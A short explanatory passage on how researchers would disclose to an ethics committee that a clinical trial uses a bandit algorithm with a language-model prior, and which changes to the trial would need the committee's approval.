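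In a trial of a bandit with a language-model prior, researchers would have to explain that the odds change and that a computer-generated guess influenced the starting odds. The committee would also need to know which changes the algorithm can make on its own. Researchers would normally need the committee's approval before adding a drug, raising a dose limit or replacing the language model during the study.
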